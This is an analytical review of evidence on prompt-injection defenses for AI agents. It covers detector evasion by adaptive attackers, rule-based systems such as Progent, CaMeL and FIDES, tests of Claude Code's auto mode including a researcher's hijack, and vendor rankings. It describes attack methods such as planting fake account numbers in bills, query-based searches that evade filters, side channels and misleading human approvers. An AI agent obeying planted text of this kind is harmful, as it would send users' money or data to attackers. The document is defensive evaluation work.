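Vendors' best reply is that few real attackers know as much or get as many tries as the attackers in these experiments. Four teams attacked versions of Protect AI's detector under different conditions, which makes it possible to check this claim.

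| Experiment | What the attacker could see | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | Everything inside the agent and detector | Gradients | Detector caught 1 to 10% of attacks |
| Hackett and colleagues | The detector's confidence score | Repeated word changes | 68% of injections evaded version 2 |
| Nasr and colleagues | The detector's verdict and score, and the agent's response | Up to 800 queries | 90% of attacks succeeded (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
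| Ma and colleagues | Only how often an attack worked | Six rounds of rewriting | 15% of attacks succeeded (GPT-4o-mini) |

The attacker in the last row is the most like an ordinary criminal. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know which defense the agent uses or exactly what the user will ask. The attacker can only plant text and see whether it works, for example by checking whether money has arrived. This attacker succeeded in 52 per cent of cases against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, so the detector stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. But it also reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by a quarter to a half. The attack success rate in the Nasr experiment is much higher partly because it used a different agent, which the attackers could beat every time when it had no defense.

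Even this weaker attacker did much better when users told the agent to do whatever a web page or document said, such as working through a to-do list. In these cases, attacks succeeded 46 to 54 per cent of the time against three filters, including Protect AI's. The planted text could be another item on the list and didn't need to look like an instruction to the agent.

Access to a model's internal workings may matter less than vendors suggest. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared a gradient attack, which requires such access, with a method that only sent queries and read the answers. On a small open model, the gradient attack succeeded in 24 per cent of cases and the query method in 45 per cent. Knowing how a defense works helps attackers, but they can succeed without that knowledge. In the Nasr experiment, the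 search beat MELON in 76 per cent of cases on one model without information about how MELON worked, and in 95 per cent with full knowledge.

Attacks often fail on systems other than the one they were made for, which is a stronger point in vendors' favor. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks developed on small open models didn't work on GPT-5. Even with direct access to GPT-5, their best method had a success rate of only about 5 per cent. Jain's team replayed successful sequences of attempts, which worked again in 67 per cent of trials on the same model but in only 12 per cent on other models.

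Attackers who can use the same model and security product can therefore practise without the victim seeing their failures. Getting access is easy when anyone can buy or download the product. Practising on a similar product may also help. Hackett's team used Protect AI's free detector to learn which words to change, then attacked Azure Prompt Shield. This raised the evasion rate for seven of the eight word techniques, by up to ten percentage points.

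Against the filters on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search needed between 21 and 46 queries, far below the limit of 800. An attacker could make that many attempts in an afternoon on a private copy. Making them against a company's live agent would be riskier, because someone might notice.

### Does layering help?

Nasr's team ran the same filters with the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and with MetaSecAlign, a version of that model with additional training against injections. Comparing the two shows what a second layer adds. The figures in brackets are the median numbers of queries used in successful searches.

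| Added defense | Ordinary Llama | Llama trained to resist injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (14) | 96% (37) |
| Prompt Guard | 99% (22) | 95% (53.5) |
| Model Armor | 82% (22) | 82% (70) |
| Protect AI | 94% (22) | 94% (61) |
| PIGuard | 61% (45) | 64% (93) |
| MELON | 95% (13) | 84% (77) |

Except with MELON, the additional training barely changed how often the attacker eventually succeeded, but it made the attacker work about two to six times as long. A company that notices failed attempts and blocks whoever is making them would benefit from the delay. The experiment didn't include this kind of blocking, so it can't show how many attacks a good monitoring team would stop.

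There is some evidence that remembering earlier attempts helps defending models. When Jain's team let them keep the conversation history, attackers' success rate fell from 57 to 31 per cent. But all the attempts in that test came through a single conversation, and attempts are harder to connect when an attacker sends separate emails or edits different web pages.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for layering defenses, although it reaches a different conclusion. The attacker talked directly to a chatbot and tried to extract three secrets from its instructions, making ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds. Five defenses that relied on language models or filtered incoming text each broke when used alone, after 39 to 277 rounds. With all five combined, 23 of 5,000 attempts leaked something,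 but none came close to revealing a secret. The worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where a single secret counts for 0.30.

Deep's team emphasizes another result, that a filter checking the chatbot's answers for text from its instructions allowed no leaks in 15,000 attempts. However, the scoring program also looked for exact text from the instructions. An answer that gave away a secret in altered form could have passed the filter and still counted as no leak, so the perfect score follows largely from how the team measured success. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper recommends that companies verify their defenses with tools like Swept AI's.

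The same experiment shows that a vendor's test can mislead if it is too short. None of the five defenses had leaked everything after 25 rounds, or 250 attempts, but all of them did later, usually in a sudden jump after a long period of failed attempts.

### Do real attackers adapt?

Criminals have started to attack agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the instructions that people have planted on live web pages, because earlier research had demonstrated the attacks in controlled settings.

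At least some attackers also target the defense itself. In March 2026 the internet company Cloudflare found scripts on its platform with hidden instructions meant to manipulate its AI detection systems, according to its *Adversarial deception* (2026). Cloudflare sells security services, but here it was reporting an attack on its own product. It is much less clear how many attackers refine an attack over dozens of attempts against one vendor's guardrail.

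Most attackers probably don't adapt to a particular defense as long as simpler attacks keep working. Nasr's team accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers. A vendor could reasonably advertise that benefit and support it with results like Ma's. But adapting is getting easier, because the attacker in several of these experiments was an ordinary language model told to keep rewriting its attacks. Hofer's team found that more capable models wrote more effective injections, although some refused to write them.

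Vendors can also reply that their own red teams, the people or programs they use to attack their products, already do this work. The number of attacks is a poor measure of how well they do it. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a large collection of successful attacks may repeat the same attack many times. A red team that made 10,000 attempts may therefore have tried only a few ideas. Zorz also reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

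## Evidence on products that restrict what an agent may do

The strongest response to the adaptive-attack results is to assume that the model will sometimes obey an attacker and to limit what the model can do when that happens, instead of trying to recognize malicious text.

Most of the evidence comes from research systems, mainly Progent and CaMeL. Commercial products that restrict an agent's actions use the same idea, so the research systems are the best available guide to what they could achieve.

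### One tool call, from proposal to refusal

Progent checks every tool call against a list of rules. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, illustrate it with an agent that has to carry out a to-do list from an email. (Shi also led the work on PromptArmor.) The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's own Slack account, "alice". One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. When the agent reads it, the policy has four rules:

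| Tool | What the policy allows |
|---|---|
| Search emails | Only the sender and subject of the to-do email |
| Read emails | Only the 20 most recent |
| Look up Slack details | Any call |
| Send a Slack message | Only to alice |

The model falls for the instruction and proposes a call to the email-sending tool, with the attacker's address as the recipient and the inbox as the message. Progent handles the call as follows:

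1. It holds the call and looks up the rules for that tool, starting with any that forbid the call.
2. It finds no rule for sending email, so it refuses, because anything the policy doesn't allow is forbidden.
3. It sends the agent an error message that explains the refusal and repeats the user's task.

The agent then proposes posting the summary to alice, which matches a rule and goes through. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same result.

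However, a language model writes the rules, because nobody could write a new policy by hand for every request. The model writes the first policy from the user's request alone, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. In the example, this policy allows only the search for the to-do email. After the agent reads the list, the model proposes adding the other tools.

An attacker could use these updates to ask for more permissions. Progent therefore compares each new policy with the old one, using a program that solves logical formulas. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

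A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Without approval, an update can shrink the agent's permissions but never expand them. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It doesn't guarantee that the first policy was strict enough.

### Tracking where data came from

Rules about tools and recipients work less well when the user tells the agent to take the details from a document. In AgentDojo's bill-payment task, for example, Ma and colleagues show an attack in which the planted text looks like part of the bill and gives a new account number. The filter PIGuard did not block the text, and the agent paid the attacker. A policy that allowed payments to any account would not have stopped the payment either.

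A product can catch this by recording where each piece of data came from and checking that source when the agent tries to use the data. CaMeL does this with two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program, such as "read the bill, find the account and amount, pay". The other extracts the details from the bill but can't call any tools. As the program runs, CaMeL tracks the source of every value, and before each tool call it checks whether the policy accepts those sources.

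Text planted in the bill can't add a step to the program, because the first model wrote the program before anyone opened the bill. The text can still supply a false account number, but the origin check would block the payment. The check would also block payment of a genuine bill, unless someone has marked the file as trusted or the user confirms the payment.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft research system that applies similar checks to an agent that plans as it goes. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. It hides untrusted text from the main model and blocks consequential actions that such text has influenced. If the agent needs information about the hidden text, an isolated model can answer with only yes or no, which leaves an attacker very little room to give instructions.

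### What the developers reported

Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent and on Agent Security Bench from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. In both tests the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

In those tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every request for more permissions, to simulate a careless user. The 1.0 per cent figure therefore measures how well GPT-4o wrote and revised the rules, not the effect of monotonic confinement. When the first policy was left unchanged, attacks succeeded in 2.5 per cent of cases. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, none succeeded. Only 6 per cent of updates needed approval, so reviewing them might be manageable.

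CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues cite these results and add that CaMeL processed and produced nearly three times as much text as the undefended agent.

Costa's team counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies switched on. AgentDojo's checks recorded three successes against FIDES, but the team inspected them and decided that none was a real injection.

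All of these results come from fixed attacks, which had also made many filters look nearly perfect.

### Attackers who adapt

Shi and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks on Progent. In two, the attacker told the rule-writing model to allow more tools. The third used an automated attacker. None raised the attack success rate by much, even when every change that loosened the rules was approved.

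In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a different model, the small, open Qwen2.5-7B, which both ran the agent and wrote Progent's rules. In their adaptive attack, they presented the malicious action as a routine, already authorised step, hoping the rule-writing model would permit it. They ran the experiment three times.

| | No defense, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
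|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success: banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attack success: Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attack success: office suite | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Attack success: average** | **25.8%** | **4.2%** | **2.6%** |
| User tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent clearly helped against the standard attack. The adaptive result is much weaker evidence, because the attack itself may have been ineffective. Narisetty's team suspects that the attack's gentler wording made the agent less likely to obey. They didn't try it on an undefended agent, which would have shown whether it worked at all. The office suite provides no evidence about Progent, because the attacks there failed against the small model even without a defense.

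The test was also small, using only the first eight user tasks from each of three environments. The three runs repeated the same cases, so they show that the result is repeatable, but not that it would hold for other tasks. The team didn't try an attack that uses gradients to optimize its wording, or one that works entirely through tools the policy already allows. The second omission matters more, because an attacker doesn't need to break the policy if the actions it permits are harmful enough. All four authors work for LaunchSafe, which is building its own agent security tools on this approach. They say the result is consistent with such defenses being harder to beat, but don't claim to have proved it.

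Ma and colleagues provide stronger evidence, using an automated attacker that adapts to each defense. Across five models, it succeeded in 0.5 to 7.7 per cent of cases against Progent and in no more than 1.8 per cent against CaMeL. All of CaMeL's failures were in the travel environment. Two of the travel attacks are meant only to make the agent recommend a particular hotel. CaMeL isn't designed to stop misleading text, so these attacks may explain some of the failures.

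Ma's team gave the attacker only six rounds, and used a cheaper model to write Progent's rules during the search than in the final test. An attacker who practised on the real set-up would probably do better. Nobody has yet tested Progent or CaMeL as thoroughly as Nasr's team tested filters.

The results may not carry over to other kinds of agent. *INFUSE* (2026) tested Progent and a CaMeL-style control, both adapted for agents that work through a command shell. Across five models, nine of the ten comparisons showed no clear reduction in attack success. Progent also cut the agent's usefulness by about two-thirds or more on three of the four models for which this was measured. The researchers limit this finding to their own adaptations. One possible reason is that a shell is a single tool that can read, delete and send files, so permission to use it allows a great deal.

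### The cost in lost usefulness

CaMeL's developers reported the seven-point drop in tests with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. With other models and harder tasks, the drop is much larger. The table shows the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed when nobody attacked them. The AgentDojo figures come from Ma's team and leave out the office suite. The AgentDyn figures come from Li and colleagues.

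| Benchmark and model | No defense | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 63.2% | 26.3% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 73.7% | 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 63.2% | 40.4% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDyn, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn because every task there requires the agent to change its plan. A shopping site might require a one-time code sent by email, and a program written in advance has no step for fetching it. CaMeL's attack success rate was also zero, but that is little evidence of security because it completed no tasks.

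Progent can revise its rules, but it had trouble choosing the right permissions in AgentDyn, which gives agents an average of 33 tools, compared with about 20 in AgentDojo. Li's team found that these mistakes built up over long tasks until Progent was blocking almost every useful tool.

AgentDyn's own attacks are fixed, but Ma's team also ran its adaptive attacker on the benchmark. On everyday tasks with GPT-4o-mini, attacks on Progent succeeded in 28.5 per cent of cases, while the agent completed only 5 per cent of ordinary tasks. A policy can therefore block most legitimate work and still let attacks through.

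Agents may lose less of their ability to complete tasks as designs improve. ROPE, which Ma also helped develop, tracks the origins of only the sensitive details of a tool call, such as a recipient. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 43.3 per cent of tasks with ROPE and 46.7 per cent without it, and adaptive attacks succeeded in 2.9 per cent of cases. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ROPE reduced task completion more, from 36.7 to 25.0 per cent. Better models may also reduce the loss. With FIDES, the agent completed 41 per cent of travel tasks using GPT-4o and 68 per cent using o1, which made fewer mistakes with the hidden data.

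Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of these by design, because a stranger might have written the file. With its policies on, FIDES completed 52.5 per cent of banking tasks, compared with 98.8 per cent for an ordinary agent. A company whose agents mainly do tasks like these would have to accept many refusals or weaken the policies.

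### When a vendor can claim a whole class of attacks

To justify a claim about a whole class of attacks, a vendor has to state what the product guarantees, what the guarantee assumes, and where the product enforces it. A bank could make this claim about its agent:

"The agent can't send money to an account outside the customer's list of payees. This assumes that only the customer can change the list. Our payment service checks every transfer just before sending it, and the agent has no other way to move money."

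The first sentence covers every attack with that outcome, and an engineer can check the other two by inspecting the system. The design follows the reference monitor, an old idea in computer security that Narisetty and colleagues trace to a 1972 report. A reference monitor has to check every action, resist tampering and be small enough to verify.

Where a product checks an agent's actions can limit the coverage its vendor can claim. One version of Progent runs as a proxy, a separate program between the agent and its outside tools. Customers can add it without changing the agent, but it can't check tools built into the agent. A vendor selling this version could claim coverage only for the outside tools.

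Even a correctly enforced rule can be too broad. The bank's rule doesn't limit amounts, so planted text could still make the agent send the customer's savings to the landlord. An attacker might also be on the list already, perhaps as a shop the customer once paid. On Agent Security Bench, most of Progent's failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate ones, so the model that wrote the rules allowed them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) concludes that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete policies, which people often get wrong. Microsoft's example of the leaked customer list shows how two reasonable permissions can be too broad when combined.

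Origin tracking fails if someone labels an attacker's data as trusted. In the FIDES experiment, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every place where an attack could appear. A company has no such list and must work out who can write to each field. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that tamper with the user's task, had to define CaMeL's trust labels for individual fields in each tool's results. Narisetty's team warns that the released version of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. Most of these systems also trust the user's request completely, even if the user has pasted a stranger's text into it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes an injection that starts in a database and passes from one agent to another, and the second agent might trust the message because the first agent sent it.

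Information can also leak through a side channel, without the agent sending it. Suppose an agent opens one web page if a customer's balance is above $10,000 and another if it isn't. Whoever runs the two pages learns something about the balance. FIDES blocks direct transfers of confidential data but doesn't prevent leaks through the agent's choices or timing. The FIDES paper considers a stricter guarantee but rejects it because the agent could then take almost no publicly visible action after reading confidential data. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two side channels in CaMeL itself, including one that uses errors triggered by the attacker.

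An attacker can try to deceive the person who approves an agent's actions. If the bank's agent asks the customer to add a new payee and the false bill looks genuine, the customer may well agree. Progent's perfect result with human review assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would reject malicious addresses and refuse unlimited access to payments. An ordinary user who gets several requests a day will probably do worse, so a vendor that relies on approval should test it with people like its customers.

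Finally, the harm may be in the text the agent produces. Costa's team gives the example of an email containing an instruction for the isolated model to return an empty summary. FIDES would still let the agent send that summary, because the user asked for one and the attacker didn't choose the action or the recipient. Progent and CaMeL also exclude such attacks from their scope. A false summary could persuade the customer to pay the attacker directly, and the bank's claim would still be true because the agent sent no money.

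## What reviews and security research on products in use have found

Buyers also see evidence about complete, released agents, such as vendors' own reports, blog posts by people who compromised the products, and trade press rankings. In the summer of 2026, several such reports covered Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and their results appeared to contradict one another.

Claude Code can run commands and change files on a developer's computer, and it originally asked the user to approve each such step. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic says that users approved 93 per cent of these requests and that people stop looking closely at what they approve over time. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with automatic checks. It scans incoming text and uses a classifier to block tool calls that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.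 Auto mode is part of the agent, not a separate security product, but guardrail vendors make similar claims on similar evidence.

### Two results for auto mode

Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the results of a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers tried 72 indirect injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. An attack counted as successful if it led to an action that could do irreversible harm, such as leaking sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models.

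Nineteen days later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger (writing as wunderwuzzi, 2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that, with auto mode on, a targeted attack made Claude Code run an attacker's code in 60 to 80 per cent of attempts. The number of attempts was small.

For Anthropic's result, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the attack success rate of 3/720, or 0.42 per cent of attempts, if each run counts separately. Counting by scenario is safer and gives an upper bound of 3/72, or 4.2 per cent, on the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would succeed within ten attempts.

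Neither bound applies to Rehberger's attack, because the test didn't include attacks of that kind. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed with a reader that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions planted on the website. Running ten times as many scenarios of the original kind would have lowered the second bound to 0.42 per cent, but the test would have been no more relevant to this attack.

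Rehberger's percentages measure how reliably a finished attack works, not how often attacks on Claude Code succeed. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that three versions of the attack worked in three, three and four out of five runs each. Treated as one sample, that is 10 out of 15, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 38 to 88 per cent.

### What the commissioned test measured

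Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, not the newer models tested. Attacks that succeed on one model often fail on others, as Jain's team found when it replayed them. The scenarios were new to Anthropic, but the attacker didn't adapt to auto mode.

The test also provides almost no evidence about what auto mode adds, because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks without it. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded in 0.09 per cent of attempts on average. That would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models.

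The testers also ran the test on Codex, OpenAI's rival agent. Codex's automatic check cut the attack success rate from 19.03 to 5.83 per cent, a much larger measured effect than auto mode's, though Codex still did worse overall. Anthropic notes that the testers used their own software to connect both agents to a browser, which left out the safeguards in each company's browser extension, and that OpenAI had since released a new version of its check.

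Anthropic's announcement includes two other tests in which auto mode missed far more. In one, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to test whether the classifier caught them. In the other, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests, and Anthropic checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same commands.

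| Test | Unit | Auto mode failed in |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | 720 attempts at injection | 0% |
| Apollo Research, before improvements | Artificial attacks in coding sessions | 12% |
| Apollo Research, after improvements | Artificial attacks in coding sessions | 7% |
| Paid testers' commands | 1,053 dangerous commands | 11% |
| Rehberger | 15 runs of a targeted attack | 67% |

The Apollo figures come partly from attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier. Apollo also withheld some attacks, and the improved classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks that the earlier version had missed.

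The experiment with paid testers gives good support to the more modest claim that auto mode is probably safer for most users than clicking "approve" all day. People stopped the dangerous command only 13.6 per cent of the time, falling to about 5 per cent among those who had seen 50 or more requests, while auto mode stopped it 89 per cent of the time. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The experiment doesn't show that auto mode would withstand a determined attacker.

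### Anthropic's response

Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code by asking it to summarise a web page*. By Rehberger's account, the company also described it as a convenience that relies on a "best-effort classifier" and doesn't guarantee security. The Next Web found no public statement from Anthropic about the attack.

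This was broadly consistent with Anthropic's earlier advice. When Anthropic introduced the feature in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it said some risky actions might get through and recommended using auto mode in isolated environments. The August announcement also says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk. Rehberger still thought the 0.00 per cent figure and the reply sent mixed messages. Crosley considers the reply honest and argues that Anthropic should never have marketed the number as a property of the product. That seems right, because the number measures how one set of attacks fared against particular versions of the software.

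In a few runs, Claude noticed the attack and tried to shut down the malicious program, but auto mode blocked the command. An automatic check that treats drastic actions as suspicious can interfere with an emergency response, and a success rate alone would not have shown this fault.

In early September, Anthropic released updates that narrowed what auto mode approves without asking. Crosley points out that Anthropic didn't say in the release notes whether these changes would have stopped Rehberger's attack. Rehberger's result therefore applies to the version he tested and doesn't establish whether the current version is vulnerable.

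### A ranking based on public documents

*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) rated 100 agents for the second quarter of 2026. The ranking (AIRQ) scores how exposed each agent is to attack, how much damage it could do if hijacked, and how strong its defenses are. Only 11 per cent of the agents were rated both capable and well defended.

No one attacked the agents for this review. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* describes an automated pipeline in which AI programs collect vendors' documents, vulnerability records and published research, then calculate the scores. People review the results that the pipeline flags and approve the final list. Each agent gets up to three points for each of five types of defense, and the available evidence limits the score:

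| Best available evidence | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Published research on the control, a recorded vulnerability, open code, or certification as supporting evidence | 3 |
| Detailed documentation from the vendor | 2 |
| Inference from the agent's design | 1 |
| None | 0 |

Public evidence supports only 17 per cent of the credits given for defenses. This doesn't mean that independent testers have verified 17 per cent of security controls. A control can count as publicly verifiable because its code is open, even if nobody has tested it, or because a researcher has published a way around it. The other 83 per cent may include controls that work well but that outsiders can't inspect.

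The evidence rule also affects the 11 per cent figure. An agent needs 7 of the 15 defense points to count as well defended. Adversa AI says that a closed-source agent with strong but unverifiable controls can't score above 1 for a type of defense, which would limit it to 5 points. The table allows 2 points for detailed documentation, so the published rules are not entirely consistent. Under either rule, an agent can miss the threshold because its vendor discloses little. Adversa AI says it designed the scoring to reward openness, which a buyer may reasonably want, but the score then measures disclosure as well as security.

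Neelou and colleagues call the project "independent" and "vendor-neutral", and Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) attributes it to independent researchers. All three lead authors list Adversa AI among their affiliations. In its press release, *AIRQ* (2026), Adversa AI says it led the project and helps companies attack-test their agents and protect them while they run. Contributors from NIST, Cisco, CrowdStrike and other organisations also took part. Adversa AI gains customers whenever buyers conclude that agents' own defenses are weak, so it can benefit from the review without favoring any of the 100 agents.

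The review is more useful as a survey of what vendors ship and disclose. It scores agents in their default configuration, and Neelou and colleagues found that important controls are often switched off, optional or available only at extra cost. They also found almost no correlation between a vendor's compliance certificates and its agent's defenses other than monitoring. Confirmed real-world attacks came mostly through connectors, marketplaces and software packages, while most attacks that go from an injection to a harmful action had been shown only in the laboratory. Neither a security certificate nor testing only for injection is therefore enough to show that a product covers a taxonomy.

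### An agent with one guardrail

*Securing AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that the consultancy Milliman built to show what can go wrong. The agent, a fictional travel assistant for Cornwall, England, could look up hotels and the weather and make bookings. Its main protection was a guardrail that checked whether the user's request was about travel, supported by instructions in the agent's internal prompts. The agent wasn't a product in use, but Milliman says its design is common.

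DeepKeep, an Israeli company that sells attack testing and protection for AI systems, attacked the agent through its public interface without seeing the code. It ran many automated attacks, and its researchers worked by hand on those that needed several turns of conversation. They reported nine findings. In the more serious ones, the agent inserted false records, changed the structure of its database and confirmed a free night that nobody had authorised. Milder findings included an invented story about tourists and a weather report for a region the agent wasn't meant to cover.

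This is good evidence that a topic check can't protect an agent with write access to a database, because a request can be about travel and still be harmful. But Milliman doesn't say how many attempts DeepKeep made, so readers can't calculate how often the guardrail failed.

Milliman maps the findings to OWASP's agentic list, and this mapping has the same weaknesses as the vendors' mappings. Milliman claims in its summary that attackers could bypass the guardrail across "virtually the entire OWASP taxonomy", but in the main text it claims more than half. The table of findings contains six of the ten categories. Even that count is too high, because Milliman treats the invented story as a case of rogue agents and lists code under unexpected code execution although the agent only wrote it.

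DeepKeep's own firewall then checked users' messages to the same agent. It blocked 94 per cent of attacks and 4 per cent of legitimate requests. Milliman doesn't say how many attacks were tested. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 94 per cent result would be about 83 to 99 per cent with 50 attacks, and about 92 to 95 per cent with 1,000. Milliman also doesn't say whether the attackers adapted to the firewall.

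The firewall also checked only what users typed. In another of Milliman's examples, a hotel owner plants a false notice in the hotel's database entry, and the agent later repeats it to a customer who asks an innocent question. A filter on the customer's message would not catch this. Milliman therefore recommends checking tool calls and outputs too, but it doesn't report any tests of those checks.

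### What a successful attack can prove

A single successful attack proves that a particular version and configuration of a product can fail, which gives engineers something specific to fix. It doesn't show how often the product fails, which depends on how many other attacks were unsuccessful and how often users face attacks like this one.

A test of only one product can't show which of two products is better. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports that the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, demonstrated an attack that worked on both Claude Code and Codex. If the researchers had tried only one, readers might have wrongly concluded that the other was safe.

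Counting published attacks is also a poor way to compare products' security, because researchers don't examine all products equally. Suppose 50 researchers study product A and each has a 10 per cent chance of breaking it, while five study product B and each has a 60 per cent chance. On average they will publish five attacks on A and three on B, although B is far easier to break. Neelou and colleagues warn readers to treat a clean record as a sign that nobody has looked. Their scoring has the same problem, since published attacks on an agent raise its exposure score.

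Comparing products requires testing each against the same attacks. *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a study in which Singh, Yang and Chen gave malicious software requests to Cursor, Claude Code and Codex Desktop in 4,176 runs. According to Vaughan, the agents' safeguards failed to stop 66.5 per cent of the requests overall, and Codex Desktop's failed most often, at 79.2 per cent. None of the rejections came from defenses built into the agents around the model, so the vendors would have had no grounds for crediting those defenses. The ranking holds only for attacks in which the malicious text is the task itself.

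Anthropic examined real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These figures aren't attack success rates, because they exclude sessions that weren't flagged and include harm from the agent's own mistakes. They also don't show that auto mode is safer, since people may choose it for different work.

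### Selective reporting in both directions

Vendors have an incentive to publish their best results. If a product fails in 3 per cent of scenarios, a test of 72 independent scenarios would still find no failures about 11 per cent of the time. A vendor that commissioned five such tests would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one perfect score to advertise. There is no sign that Anthropic selected its results this way, and it published the less flattering Apollo figures alongside the perfect score.

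Anthropic's staff were less careful. Weeks before the figures came out, Cat Wu said that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" (Willison, 2026). After publication, a colleague wrote in a post that Willison quotes that the announcement should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". The lethal trifecta is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Journalists can exaggerate too. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, is based on a test of 129 scenarios with auto mode on.

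Researchers and security companies have the opposite incentive. A working attack makes a good blog post, while a week of failed attempts usually goes unpublished, so the public record makes products look weaker than they are. Retelling can exaggerate the weaknesses further. Neelou and colleagues wrote that 17 per cent of defense credits had public evidence behind them, but Adversa AI's press release said that 83 per cent of vendors' security claims "cannot be independently verified". Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) went further, with a headline saying that only 11 per cent of agents "survive a single hostile document", although the reviewers had not given any agent a hostile document.

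## How independent laboratories test these products

An independent laboratory runs a product in its own environment, chooses the attacks and decides what counts as a success, so the vendor can't pick the cases or publish only its best run. Two laboratories released methods for testing AI security products in March and April 2026, but neither appears to have published any results by early December. Independent laboratories have tested older security products for longer, and there is also a record of how vendors advertise those results.

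### MITRE's tests of endpoint security

MITRE, which runs ATLAS, also maintains ATT&CK, an older catalogue of the techniques attackers use against ordinary computer networks. Its ATT&CK Evaluations test endpoint security products, which watch laptops and servers for signs of an intrusion. MITRE started the program because testers' methods varied so much that buyers couldn't compare the results. Vendors volunteer their products, and MITRE's staff imitate a real hacking group, based on public intelligence about its methods.

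The 2025 round of MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations imitated two hacking groups, Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda. SecurityWeek reports that it was the first round to include attacks on cloud infrastructure and the first to test whether products detect an attacker exploring a target. MITRE also put more emphasis on blocking attacks. According to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, the blocking tests measured how far the attacker got, for example whether the product stopped the attacker before they could steal credentials. Another test contained only harmless activity, so anything a product blocked was a false positive. Products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each had at least one.

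Several companies advertised 100 per cent detection and protection after the MITRE ATT&CK evaluation results came out, according to SC Media's *MITRE ATT&CK evaluations results bared*. MITRE says the evaluations "do not rank vendors", so each vendor can choose how to present its results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) still refers to Microsoft's "ranking" in the test, which Microsoft had used in its promotion.

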